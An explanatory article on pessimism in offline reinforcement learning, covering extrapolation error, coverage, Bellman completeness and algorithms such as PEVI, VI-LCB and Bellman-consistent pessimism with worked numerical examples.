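# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: from theorems to deep algorithms and learned reward models

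## Why learning from fixed data goes wrong, and how a lower bound helps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In most well-known methods, the program learns online by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to learn how to act from a fixed dataset of past decisions, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, without testing anything. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for learning offline. In clinical trials, online education and recommendation, the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately and can be seriously harmed by a bad experiment.

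A dataset holds little information about actions that nobody took, so a method that ranks its options by the best single estimate of their value will often choose one whose value it has overestimated. Pessimism means ranking them by a lower estimate instead, so that an option with little data behind it has to look very good before the method selects it. Much the same problem arises when developers train a language model against a learned reward.

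### States, actions and values

At each step, the environment is in a state s, the program takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value of a policy is its expected return. The behavior policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset.

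Most of the algorithms estimate a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Because the return from here equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. For the best possible policy, a′ is whichever action has the highest Q-value. Q-learning turns this equation into a training procedure: for each recorded step it computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′, and moves Q(s, a) toward it. The target contains the estimate that is still in training, and this is what researchers mean by bootstrapping. The Bellman error is the gap that remains between Q(s, a) and the expected value of its target.

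### How errors grow when no new data arrive

The maximum in the target is over every action in s′, including actions that never appear with s′ in the dataset. A neural network still estimates values for these actions by extrapolating from similar inputs in its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

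Even when extrapolation errors are as likely to be negative as positive, taking the maximum over actions tends to select an overestimate. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The largest estimate is then +1 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that online Q-learning has this problem too. In offline learning, the selected action may also lie outside the data, where the errors can be far larger.

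Bootstrapping then spreads the overestimate to earlier states, because the inflated value in s′ becomes part of the target for the state before it. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error recursively. The total error at a state and action is at most the new Bellman error there plus γ times the worst expected error at the next step. If each round of training added an error of at most δ everywhere, the total could reach δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99. The error on unseen actions may exceed even this bound, because training never directly reduces it.

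An online learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them. When it takes an overrated action, the reward is lower than expected and the estimate falls. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even be useful online, since it leads the learner to explore places it knows little about. A fixed dataset provides no such correction. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that unfamiliar states cause trouble mainly once the policy is in use, because Q-learning computes its targets only at states from the dataset. Unfamiliar actions, however, corrupt training because they enter the targets.

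Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate Q. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and they tried three kinds of data:

- all the experience from a million-step training run with a lot of random exploration;
- the experience of a second DDPG agent as it learned, with both agents training on the same stored data but only the second one acting;
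- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three cases, the agent that never acted performed much worse than the agent that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most striking because the two agents used the same algorithm and dataset, and differed only in that one of them had chosen the actions in the data. In the third, the learner had only good examples but quickly began to favor actions the expert would not have taken, because the network overestimated their value.

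Kumar and colleagues trained SAC, another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The actual returns were negative while the estimated Q-values grew enormous. The problem resembles overfitting, which more data should reduce, but enlarging the dataset did not fix it. Unseen actions would explain this, because additional expert runs mostly add more examples of what the expert does.

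Learning from fixed data does not always fail. Levine and colleagues observe that when the behavior policy picks actions uniformly at random, no action is out of distribution, and ordinary algorithms can do very well. They also cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on real robots improved it considerably.

Researchers now usually compare offline algorithms on the D4RL benchmark. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) pairs simulated tasks (robots that run, mazes, robot hands, driving) with fixed datasets. These typically contain a million steps and come from sources ranging from random and half-trained policies to experts and human demonstrators. Scores are on a linear scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert for the task. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative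 Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these two returns as −280.18 and 12,135, so a return of 6,000 scores about 51.

### A bandit with 101 arms

Neural networks and bootstrapping make the problem worse, but it exists without either. The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, which has one state, one decision, and a set of actions ("arms") that each give a random reward.

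Suppose there are 101 arms whose rewards are always 0 or 1. One good arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and appears 10,000 times in the data. The other 100 arms have a mean reward of 0.3 and appear once each. The greedy rule picks the arm with the highest average in the data. The good arm's average will be very close to 0.6, but each poor arm has a 30% chance that its only sample is a 1, so about 30 of them will have a perfect average. The greedy rule picks the good arm only if all 100 samples from the poor arms are 0, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. It therefore almost surely picks a poor arm and loses half of the available reward, despite having 10,000 samples of the good arm.

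A pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each average first. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). To have all 101 averages within their margins at once with probability 95%, it is enough to allow each arm a failure probability of 0.05/101. Solving for t gives the penalty

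b = √( ln(202/0.05) / (2n) ),

which is about 2.04 for one sample and 0.02 for 10,000. This is the penalty that Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use for bandits. The lower bounds then come out as follows.

| Arm | Samples | Average in the data | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm | 10,000 | about 0.60 | 0.02 | about 0.58 |
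| Poor arm, sample was 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.04 | −1.04 |
| Poor arm, sample was 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 |

With these sample sizes, the lower-bound rule always picks the good arm, because a poor arm's lower bound cannot exceed −1.04 even if its single sample pays 1. Since rewards are never negative, a bound of −1.04 carries no information, which is appropriate for a single sample. Even if every sample paid 1, a poor arm would need 24 of them to overtake the good arm.

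The example is extreme, but the greedy rule can fail this way with more data too. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any loss L below 0.3 and any sample size of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies more than 90% of the data and the greedy rule still loses at least L on average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the cause a spurious correlation. The same data determine both the arms' errors and which arm is chosen, so the chosen arm's error is not zero on average, even though each individual arm's error is.

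Copying the arm that appears most often in the data also solves this bandit, because the good arm makes up 99% of the samples. But if one of the poor arms had 20,000 samples, copying would pick that arm, while the lower-bound rule would compute about 0.29 for it and still choose the good one. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best arm supplies more than half of the data, the expected loss from copying the most frequent arm shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, much faster than their guarantee for the lower-bound rule. They also show that no single setting of the penalty is optimal both in that case and on more mixed data.

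### What the lower bound guarantees

The argument for the rule takes a few lines. Write r(a) for the true mean reward of arm a, m(a) for its average in the data and b(a) for its penalty, and suppose that every average is within its penalty of the truth. Then L(a) = m(a) − b(a) is never above r(a). Let â be the arm with the highest L, and let c be any other arm we would like to compete with. Then

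r(c) − r(â) ≤ r(c) − L(â) ≤ r(c) − L(c) ≤ 2b(c).

The first step holds because L(â) is a true lower bound, the second because â has the highest lower bound, and the third because m(c) is at most b(c) below r(c). The final bound does not depend on the penalty of the chosen arm. In the example, with c as the good arm, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.04.

For the greedy rule, the same reasoning gives only the bound b(c) + b(â). Because â is not known in advance, the bound must allow for the largest penalty, 2.04. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a guarantee of losing at most about 2 is vacuous.

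The arm c in this proof is a comparator, and it need not be the best arm, which matters when the best arm has hardly any data. If the 0.6 arm had a single sample and some 0.5 arm had 10,000, the guarantee against the 0.6 arm would be useless, but the rule would still do nearly as well as the 0.5 arm. Pessimism cannot discover an excellent option that the dataset barely covers. The same holds for policies in longer problems, where the guarantee compares the learned policy with any fixed policy, called the comparator policy.

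Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the asymmetry more generally. They show that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, the loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if *at least one* good option is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate among *all* the options, so a single badly overestimated option can ruin the result. Pessimism reduces overestimation but increases underestimation, which is a good trade unless every good option ends up heavily underestimated.

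These are worst-case bounds, so it is less certain how often this matters in practice. Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic tasks will usually come close to the worst case, since bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies have very uncertain values. A greedy method will then overestimate some of the uncertain policies and probably select a bad one. They don't prove this, but it fits the Hopper and HalfCheetah results. Jin and colleagues prove a theorem for problems with many steps, using a method that subtracts a penalty of this kind at every step.

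### Coverage

With many states and steps, counting samples per arm no longer works, so theorists use a coverage coefficient instead. Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time a policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset with that state and action. The policy's coverage coefficient is the largest ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all state-action pairs. It is 1 if the data match the policy exactly. If the policy spends 20% of its discounted time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 20. If the policy ever reaches a pair that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

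In the bandit, the policy "always play arm a" has the coefficient 1/μ(a). The dataset has 10,100 samples, so the coefficient is 1.01 for the good arm and 10,100 for each poor one. Dividing the dataset size by the coefficient gives the number of samples relevant to the policy, which is 10,000 for the good arm and one for each poor arm. Typical error bounds grow with the square root of the ratio of the coefficient to the dataset size, so a coefficient 100 times larger requires 100 times as much data for the same bound.

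All-policy coverage is the assumption that the coefficient is reasonably small for every policy the algorithm might consider. Single-policy coverage, also called partial coverage, requires this only for the comparator policy. The greedy rule's guarantee depends on all-policy coverage, which the bandit data fail badly. The lower-bound rule's guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, which the data satisfy with a coefficient of 1.01.

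All-policy coverage may be unattainable even for someone who designs the dataset. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million paths, and however one spreads the data, some path has a coefficient at least as large as the number of paths. But the plain ratio can overstate the difficulty. If the value functions have a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few features, data from one state also help estimate the values of others. Jiang and Xie describe refined coefficients that account for this and can be finite even where the plain ratio is infinite.

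### What the value functions must be able to represent

Guarantees for large problems also need assumptions about the function class, the set of Q-functions the algorithm can choose from (for example, everything a given network can express). Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true Q-function. Realizability and enough data from the right distribution are sufficient in ordinary supervised learning but not with bootstrapping, even if the algorithm only evaluates one fixed policy and so never takes a maximum over actions, which would tend to select overestimated values.

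A small example, similar to one Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996, shows why. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. Let the function class assign the value w to A and 2w to B, where w is the only parameter to learn. Realizability holds because w = 0 gives the true values. The data are unlimited and split evenly between the two states.

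If bootstrapping starts from a nonzero w, both states have the target 2γw, because both lead to B. But the function class always gives B twice the value of A, so no w fits both targets. Least squares sets the new w to 1.2γ times the old one. With γ = 0.99, the estimate grows by about 19% each round, and after 50 rounds it is more than 5,000 times its starting value.

Bellman completeness failed here. The Bellman operator turns a value function into its expected targets, and a function class is Bellman complete if applying the operator to any function in the class gives a function in the class. Every round of bootstrapping is then a regression problem whose correct answer is in the class.

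Completeness is an awkward assumption because adding functions to a class can destroy it, whereas adding functions can never destroy realizability (Che, 2025, *A Tutorial*). In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, the larger class with the free number w is not, and the still larger class of all functions on the two states is complete again. So a bigger network, the usual remedy for a model that fits poorly, is not guaranteed to help here.

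Che also collects results on which combinations of assumptions make the problem solvable with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Completeness with all-policy coverage is enough. Realizability for every policy with all-policy coverage is not enough in general, but it is enough if the dataset consists of whole trajectories from a behavior policy rather than isolated steps. Single-policy coverage requires stronger assumptions about the function class. Realizability for a single policy is then not enough, even with whole trajectories. One sufficient condition is that the problem is a linear Markov decision process, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Jin and colleagues work out their penalty in full for this setting.

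## Pessimistic value iteration: subtracting the width of a confidence interval

Jin and colleagues extend the bandit's lower-bound rule to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts a penalty at every step so that bootstrapping does not carry overestimates back to earlier steps.

PEVI is for tasks that last a fixed number of steps H, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. The dataset contains K complete runs. Whoever collected it may have chosen actions in any way, even by adapting to earlier runs, as long as the recorded rewards and next states come from the same environment the policy will act in.

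### Three sources of loss

Let Q̂ₕ(s, a) and V̂ₕ(s) be a method's estimates at step h, and let π̂ be the policy it derives from them. Write Tₕ(s, a) for the true expected value of r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′), which is what Q̂ₕ(s, a) should equal. The error is eₕ(s, a) = Tₕ(s, a) − Q̂ₕ(s, a), so a negative error means that the estimate is too high. Jin and colleagues prove that the gap between the value of the optimal policy π* and the value of π̂ is exactly the sum of three terms:

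- **Spurious correlation:** minus the expected sum of the errors eₕ along the path of the learned policy π̂.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty:** the expected sum of the errors eₕ along the path of the optimal policy π*.
- **Optimization error:** the expected sum, along the path of π*, of the estimated value of the optimal policy's action minus the estimated value of the learned policy's action.

The bandit with 101 arms shows how the terms combine. The greedy rule picked a poor arm whose true mean is 0.3 but whose average in the data is 1, so the error for that arm is −0.7 and the spurious correlation is +0.7. The good arm's average is about right, so the intrinsic uncertainty is about 0. The optimization error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which is negative because the rule picked the arm with the higher estimate. The three terms sum to 0.3, the difference between the two arms' true means.

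A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate has an optimization error of at most zero. Intrinsic uncertainty is also fairly harmless, since the optimal policy does not depend on the data and there is no reason for the errors along its path to be unusually large. The spurious correlation is the hard term because the learned policy does depend on the data. The errors along its path therefore need not average out, as the bandit showed, and they occur at state-action pairs that can't be identified before seeing the data.

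### The algorithm, backward in time

PEVI requires a penalty bₕ(s, a) that is at least as large as the estimation error. Let T̂ₕ(s, a) be an estimate of Tₕ(s, a) from the data. The penalty is an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

|T̂ₕ(s, a) − Tₕ(s, a)| ≤ bₕ(s, a) for every state, action and step at once.

The algorithm then starts at the end of the task, where the future is simplest:

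1. Set V̂ at step H + 1 to zero, because no reward follows the last step.
2. For step h, beginning with H, fit T̂ₕ by regression, with r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) as the target for each recorded state and action.
3. Compute the penalty bₕ(s, a) and subtract it from T̂ₕ(s, a).
4. Clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that can remain. This gives Q̂ₕ(s, a).
5. In each state, let the policy take the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, and let V̂ₕ be that highest value.
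6. Move back one step and repeat from line 2 until h = 1.

The targets in line 2 include the penalties from later steps, so an action gets a low estimate if it is poorly covered or if it leads to states where every action is poorly covered. PEVI subtracts this penalty, whereas online algorithms often add a term of the same form as a bonus to encourage the learner to try uncertain actions.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path:

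V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[ bₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ].

The proof shows that the error eₕ always lies between 0 and 2bₕ. T̂ₕ is within bₕ of Tₕ, so T̂ₕ − bₕ lies between Tₕ − 2bₕ and Tₕ. Clipping preserves both bounds because Tₕ lies in the permitted range. The spurious correlation is at most zero because no error is negative, and the optimization error is at most zero because the policy is greedy. This leaves only the intrinsic uncertainty, in which each error is at most 2bₕ.

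This is the bandit argument repeated at every step, and again the comparator need not be optimal. Jiang and Xie derive the same bound for any comparator policy in the discounted setting. The inequality holds without any coverage assumption, but if the data don't cover the comparator's path, the penalties there are large and the bound is useless.

### Linear problems

PEVI requires a penalty that is both valid and small, and Jin and colleagues find one for linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs). In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features, φ(s, a), with length at most 1. The expected target Tₕ is therefore linear in φ for any value function V̂ₕ₊₁, so the regression in line 2 can be ordinary ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights.

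The uncertainty depends on the matrix Λₕ, which is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs at step h. The penalty is

bₕ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ), with β = c·d·H·√log(2dHK/ξ),

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. From a Bayesian point of view, the square root is the standard deviation that remains in the predicted value after seeing the data, if the noise has variance 1.

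Suppose there are two features, and the data at some step contain action A, with features (1, 0), 99 times and action B, with features (0, 1), three times. Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. Actions C and D never appear in the data.

| Action | Features | Times in the data | Penalty divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 99 | 0.10 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.50 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.40 |
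| D | (0.96, 0.28) | 0 | 0.17 |

Action D never appears in the data, but its penalty is much smaller than B's because its features point almost the same way as A's. The penalty depends on how much data there is in each direction, not on whether the action itself appears. Another 9,900 samples of A would reduce A's penalty to 0.01β but leave B's at 0.50β and C's at about 0.40β. Adding 96 samples of B instead would give every action with features of length 1 a penalty of 0.10β.

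If the data cover the optimal policy's feature directions in proportion to K, the loss is at most of order d^{3/2}H²/√K, up to logarithms. The factor β contributes dH, summing over H steps contributes another H, and the average of the square root contributes √(d/K). Halving this bound takes four times as many runs. One factor of √d comes from the proof technique. V̂ₕ₊₁ is estimated from the same data as the regression at step h, so Jin and colleagues have to bound the regression error for every value function the algorithm might have produced. When they give each step its own share of the runs, β shrinks to order √d·H. Each regression then has only K/H runs, which multiplies the bound by √H, so splitting the data tightens the bound when the task has fewer steps than features.

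They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset for which the loss is, on average, at least a constant times the same sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal path. In their construction, only the first action matters, and it leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or to one that gives no reward. Two actions have different chances of reaching the good state, and every other action has the lower of the two chances. Suppose the chances are 0.55 and 0.50, and the better action appears only 25 times in the data. Its observed success rate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data cannot reliably show which action is better. If 100 steps remain, choosing the wrong action lowers the expected total reward by 5, a loss that pessimism cannot prevent.

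The upper and lower bounds differ by the factor β. With 50 features and 100 steps, the dH part of β alone is 5,000. Jin and colleagues therefore describe PEVI as minimax optimal (the best possible in the worst case) only up to factors of the dimension and horizon. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) tightens the analysis by weighting each sample in the regression by the inverse of its estimated variance, so that noisy transitions count for less.

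### Finite tables of states and actions

A problem with S states and A actions is also a linear MDP, with one feature for each state-action pair. Λ then counts visits, and the penalty is β/√(n + 1) for a pair that appears n times at that step. If transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy follows a single path, and the bound on the loss is 2β times the sum of 1/√(n + 1) along that path. For a ten-step path whose pairs each appear 99 times, the sum is 1. If one of the ten pairs is missing from the data, the sum rises to 1.9. Visits to pairs off the path do not affect the bound, so the learned policy can be far better than a behavior policy that mostly took bad actions.

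But d equals SA here, which makes β very large, and an analysis designed for the tabular case gives better rates. Rashidinejad and colleagues study VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds) for discounted problems. Its penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as in the bandit, but is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. They measure how well the data covers the optimal policy with the coverage coefficient C*.

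They wanted a single method that works without knowing C*, from pure expert data (C* = 1) to broad mixtures. Imitation is efficient near C* = 1 but fails on mixed data, while most offline algorithms assumed all-policy coverage. Their cleanest result is for contextual bandits, where there are many states but each run has only one decision. The expected loss of the lower-bound rule with N samples is of order

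√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N,

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. When C* is close to 1, the S/N term dominates, and the error falls in proportion to the amount of data instead of its square root. The data then contain few actions other than the best one, so the best action usually has the smallest penalty, and the main remaining loss comes from states in which the best action never appears. As C* increases, the rate changes smoothly to the usual 1/√N.

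Copying the most frequent action is not a safe substitute for the lower-bound rule, even when most of the data are good. For any C* between 1 and 2, there is a contextual bandit in which copying loses at least C* − 1 as the data grow to infinity, because a bad action can be the most common one in a few states. With 100 states, 100,000 samples and C* = 1.1, the lower-bound rule's rate is about 0.011, ignoring constants and logarithms, while copying can lose 0.1 with any amount of data.

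The result is less complete for problems with many steps. VI-LCB has a loss of order S/((1 − γ)⁴N) when C* exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/N, and √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) in general. The lower bound contains C* − 1 where the general upper bound contains C*, so the two do not match when the data is mostly expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB is optimal there too, and confirm this in a three-step example. A general proof is difficult because the choice of action depends on estimated future values as well as penalties. A well-covered optimal action has a small penalty, but errors at later steps can still make it look worse than other actions.

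The version of VI-LCB in the theorem is also impractical as written. It splits the data into about log N/(1 − γ) batches and uses a new batch for each update to keep the estimates independent. With a million transitions and γ = 0.99, each batch has about 720 transitions. Even if all of them shared one state and action, the stated penalty would be more than seven times the largest possible return, so the algorithm would never update its starting policy, which takes the most frequent action in the first batch. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the splitting is unnecessary in practice.

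*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) removed the splitting from the theory as well and replaced the Hoeffding penalty with one based on Bernstein's inequality. The Hoeffding penalty allows for next-state values anywhere from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), whereas the Bernstein penalty uses their estimated variance. If γ is 0.99 and the next-state values have a standard deviation of 5, the main part of the penalty scales with 5 instead of 100. Reusing the data and changing the penalty each reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

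The table gives the number of samples needed for a loss of at most ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example has 100 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a largest possible return of 100.

| Method | Samples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB with a Hoeffding penalty | SC*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | 2 trillion |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with variance reduction | SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) + SC*/((1 − γ)⁴ε) | 20.2 billion |
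| VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty | SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 200 million |

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form as the last row, so the rate cannot improve except by logarithmic factors. The Bernstein version reaches this rate at every level of accuracy, while variance reduction, a more elaborate way of lowering the noise in the updates, reaches it only once the dataset is very large. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the corresponding rate is H⁴SC*/ε². The theorems also hold with a smaller, clipped coefficient, which caps the optimal policy's visit frequency for each pair at 1/S.

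The number of actions does not appear in these rates. A dataset much too small to estimate all S²A transition probabilities can still be large enough to find a good policy, because the penalties remove the unreliable parts of the model.

The result establishes how the required amount of data scales, but not how much data a given problem needs. The constant in Li and colleagues' upper bound is about 3 million, which they call conservative, and the constant in their lower bound is 1/25,088. The bounds therefore differ by a factor of roughly 76 billion, even without the logarithmic factor.

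### What a penalty at every point requires

PEVI's general theorem assumes a valid penalty, and finding one is the difficult part. The penalty must exceed the error at every state and action simultaneously, including those far from the data. It can be computed from counts for tables and from Λ for linear regression. Neural networks have no comparable formula, so practical methods use heuristics such as the disagreement among several networks.

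The function class must also satisfy a stronger condition than Bellman completeness. Jiang and Xie explain that completeness covers only functions in the class, but PEVI computes its targets from functions that have had a penalty subtracted, and these may no longer be in the class. In the example with two features, C's features are 0.6 times A's plus 0.8 times B's. The penalty is 0.10 at A and 0.50 at B, so if it were linear in the features, it would be 0.46 at C, but it is 0.40. Subtracting it from a linear estimate therefore gives a function that is not linear.

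The usual remedy is to assume that the Bellman operator maps every function into the class. Jiang and Xie prove that if the class consists of all linear functions of some features, this assumption forces the environment to be a linear MDP with those same features. Completeness alone is a much weaker assumption. For example, if every reward is zero, a class of functions that depend only on the action is complete, however complicated the transitions are. PEVI's assumption therefore restricts the environment itself, which a designer cannot change by choosing a different class of value functions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to arbitrary deep-network features can create misleading confidence. He suggests fitting value functions by ridge regression and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the length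 of the task, which would indicate that the linear class is wrong.

Pointwise penalties can also require more coverage than the problem needs. Suppose a comparator policy takes actions with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, so its average feature vector is (0.5, 0.5), and the data consist of 99 samples in the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). PEVI's penalty is about 0.71β for each action, and more diagonal data would hardly reduce it. But the data determine the sum of the two weights very well, and the policy's average reward depends only on that sum. The same formula applied to the average feature vector gives a penalty of 0.07β. To benefit from this, a method must lower-bound the value of a whole policy instead of each action separately. Bellman-consistent pessimism does this by evaluating each policy with the worst value function consistent with the data.

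## Bellman-consistent pessimism: the worst value function the data allow

PEVI lowers the estimate of each action separately, so its estimates can all be low at once, even when no single value function that fits the data is that low everywhere. Suppose a one-step task has three actions with rewards between 0 and 10, and every function in the class gives action C the average of A's and B's values. The data contain only C and put its expected reward between 4.9 and 5.1. A could then be worth 0 if B is worth about 10, and vice versa. A method that bounds each action separately has to give both A and B a lower bound of 0, so a policy that takes each of them half the time also gets 0. But no function that fits the data gives both actions a value of 0, and the lowest value any of these functions gives the mixed policy is 4.9.

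In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) extend this reasoning to tasks with many steps. For each policy, they take the set of value functions consistent with the data, known as the version space. They score the policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it in the initial state, and select the policy with the highest score. The initial state is enough because every run starts there, so the policy's value there is its whole expected return. The function that attains the minimum may still overestimate the policy's value in other states.

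### Which value functions fit the data

The dataset consists of n independent transitions (s, a, r, s′). There is a set Π of candidate policies and a class F of value functions that range from 0 to V, the largest possible return. Write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s. If f is the Q-function of π, its Bellman error is zero everywhere, so an obvious test is whether the mean squared Bellman error on the data is small. The simplest estimate of that is

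average of ( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) )².

When transitions are random, this estimate is wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose state S leads to X or Y with equal chance, X ends the run with a reward of 0, and Y ends it with a reward of 10. With only one action and no discounting, the true values of S, X and Y are 5, 0 and 10. In a dataset of whole runs, half of the transitions start in S, a quarter in X and a quarter in Y.

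| Values of S, X, Y | Simple estimate | Part due to noise in the targets | True mean squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 10 (correct) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 5, 2.5, 7.5 (wrong) | 6.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 |

The wrong function gets the better score. The simple estimate adds the variance of the targets to the squared Bellman error, and a function can reduce this variance by giving X and Y more similar values. In ordinary regression, the label noise is the same for every candidate function, so it doesn't affect which one scores best. Here the noise depends on f, because f is part of the target. Jiang and Xie credit Baird with identifying this problem in 1995. It is called the double-sampling problem because Baird's solution was to draw two independent next states from each state and action. That works in a simulator, but a fixed dataset usually has only one next state for each recorded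 decision.

Antos and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2008 that works with a fixed dataset: estimate the noise and subtract it. Keep f fixed in the targets and look for the function g in F that predicts them best. Whatever error g still makes is an estimate of the noise. The corrected loss is

E(f, π) = average of ( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) )² − min over g in F of the average of ( g(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) )².

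In the example, the best g is (5, 0, 10) for both candidates, and the subtraction gives the last column of the table. The correction is accurate only if F contains the expected target of every f in F, a condition called Bellman completeness.

The version space of π consists of every f in F with E(f, π) at most some threshold ε. The threshold has to be large enough that sampling noise does not exclude the true Q-function of any candidate policy. Xie and colleagues use

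ε = 139 V² log( |F||Π|/δ ) / n,

where |F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and policies and δ is the allowed probability of failure. They add another term if F contains the Q-functions only approximately. The classes can be enormous, since only the logarithm of their size matters. The same construction also works with a set of environment models in place of value functions.

### The guarantee and its proof

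Let J(π) be the true expected return of π, π̂ the policy that the method selects, c any comparator policy in Π, and C the comparator's coverage coefficient. Under realizability and Bellman completeness, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(c) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × V/(1 − γ) × √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

The proof begins like the one for bandits. Let L(π) be the lowest initial value in the version space of π. The true Q-function is in that space, so L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. Since π̂ has the highest L, the loss J(c) − J(π̂) is at most J(c) − L(c), which involves only the comparator policy c.

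What remains is to show that L(c) is not far below J(c). Let f be the function that attains L(c). An exact identity relates its error in the initial state to its Bellman errors:

f(s₀, c) − J(c) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average Bellman error of f over the comparator's visits.

For example, if f is 0.01 below its own Bellman target everywhere and γ is 0.99, it underestimates the return by 1. The absolute value of the average Bellman error is at most the root mean square error. The mean square error over the comparator's visits is at most C times that over the data, and completeness ensures that the latter is small for every function in the version space, so the bound follows.

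Older analyses reached the same rate, but with C replaced by the largest coefficient of any policy. The behavior policy, which produced the data, has a coefficient of 1, so if it is one of the candidates, the learned policy cannot be much worse than it.

The explicit constants in the proof are too large to be practical. With γ = 0.99, returns of up to 100, a million value functions, half a million policies, C = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, a million transitions give a bound of about 5,900. No policy can lose more than 100, and bringing the bound down to that level would take about 3.5 billion transitions.

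However, the coefficient C can be much smaller than the ratio of visit frequencies. Xie and colleagues define it as the largest ratio of squared Bellman errors under the two distributions, over all functions in F. Jiang and Xie show that one can average the comparator's Bellman errors before squaring them, so that errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the example with actions A, B and C, the data contain only action C, which the mixed policy never takes, so its ratio of visit frequencies is infinite. The ratio of squared errors is also infinite, because a function can be too high at A and too low at B but exactly right at C. But the average error over A and B always equals the error at C, so the coefficient based on averages is 1.

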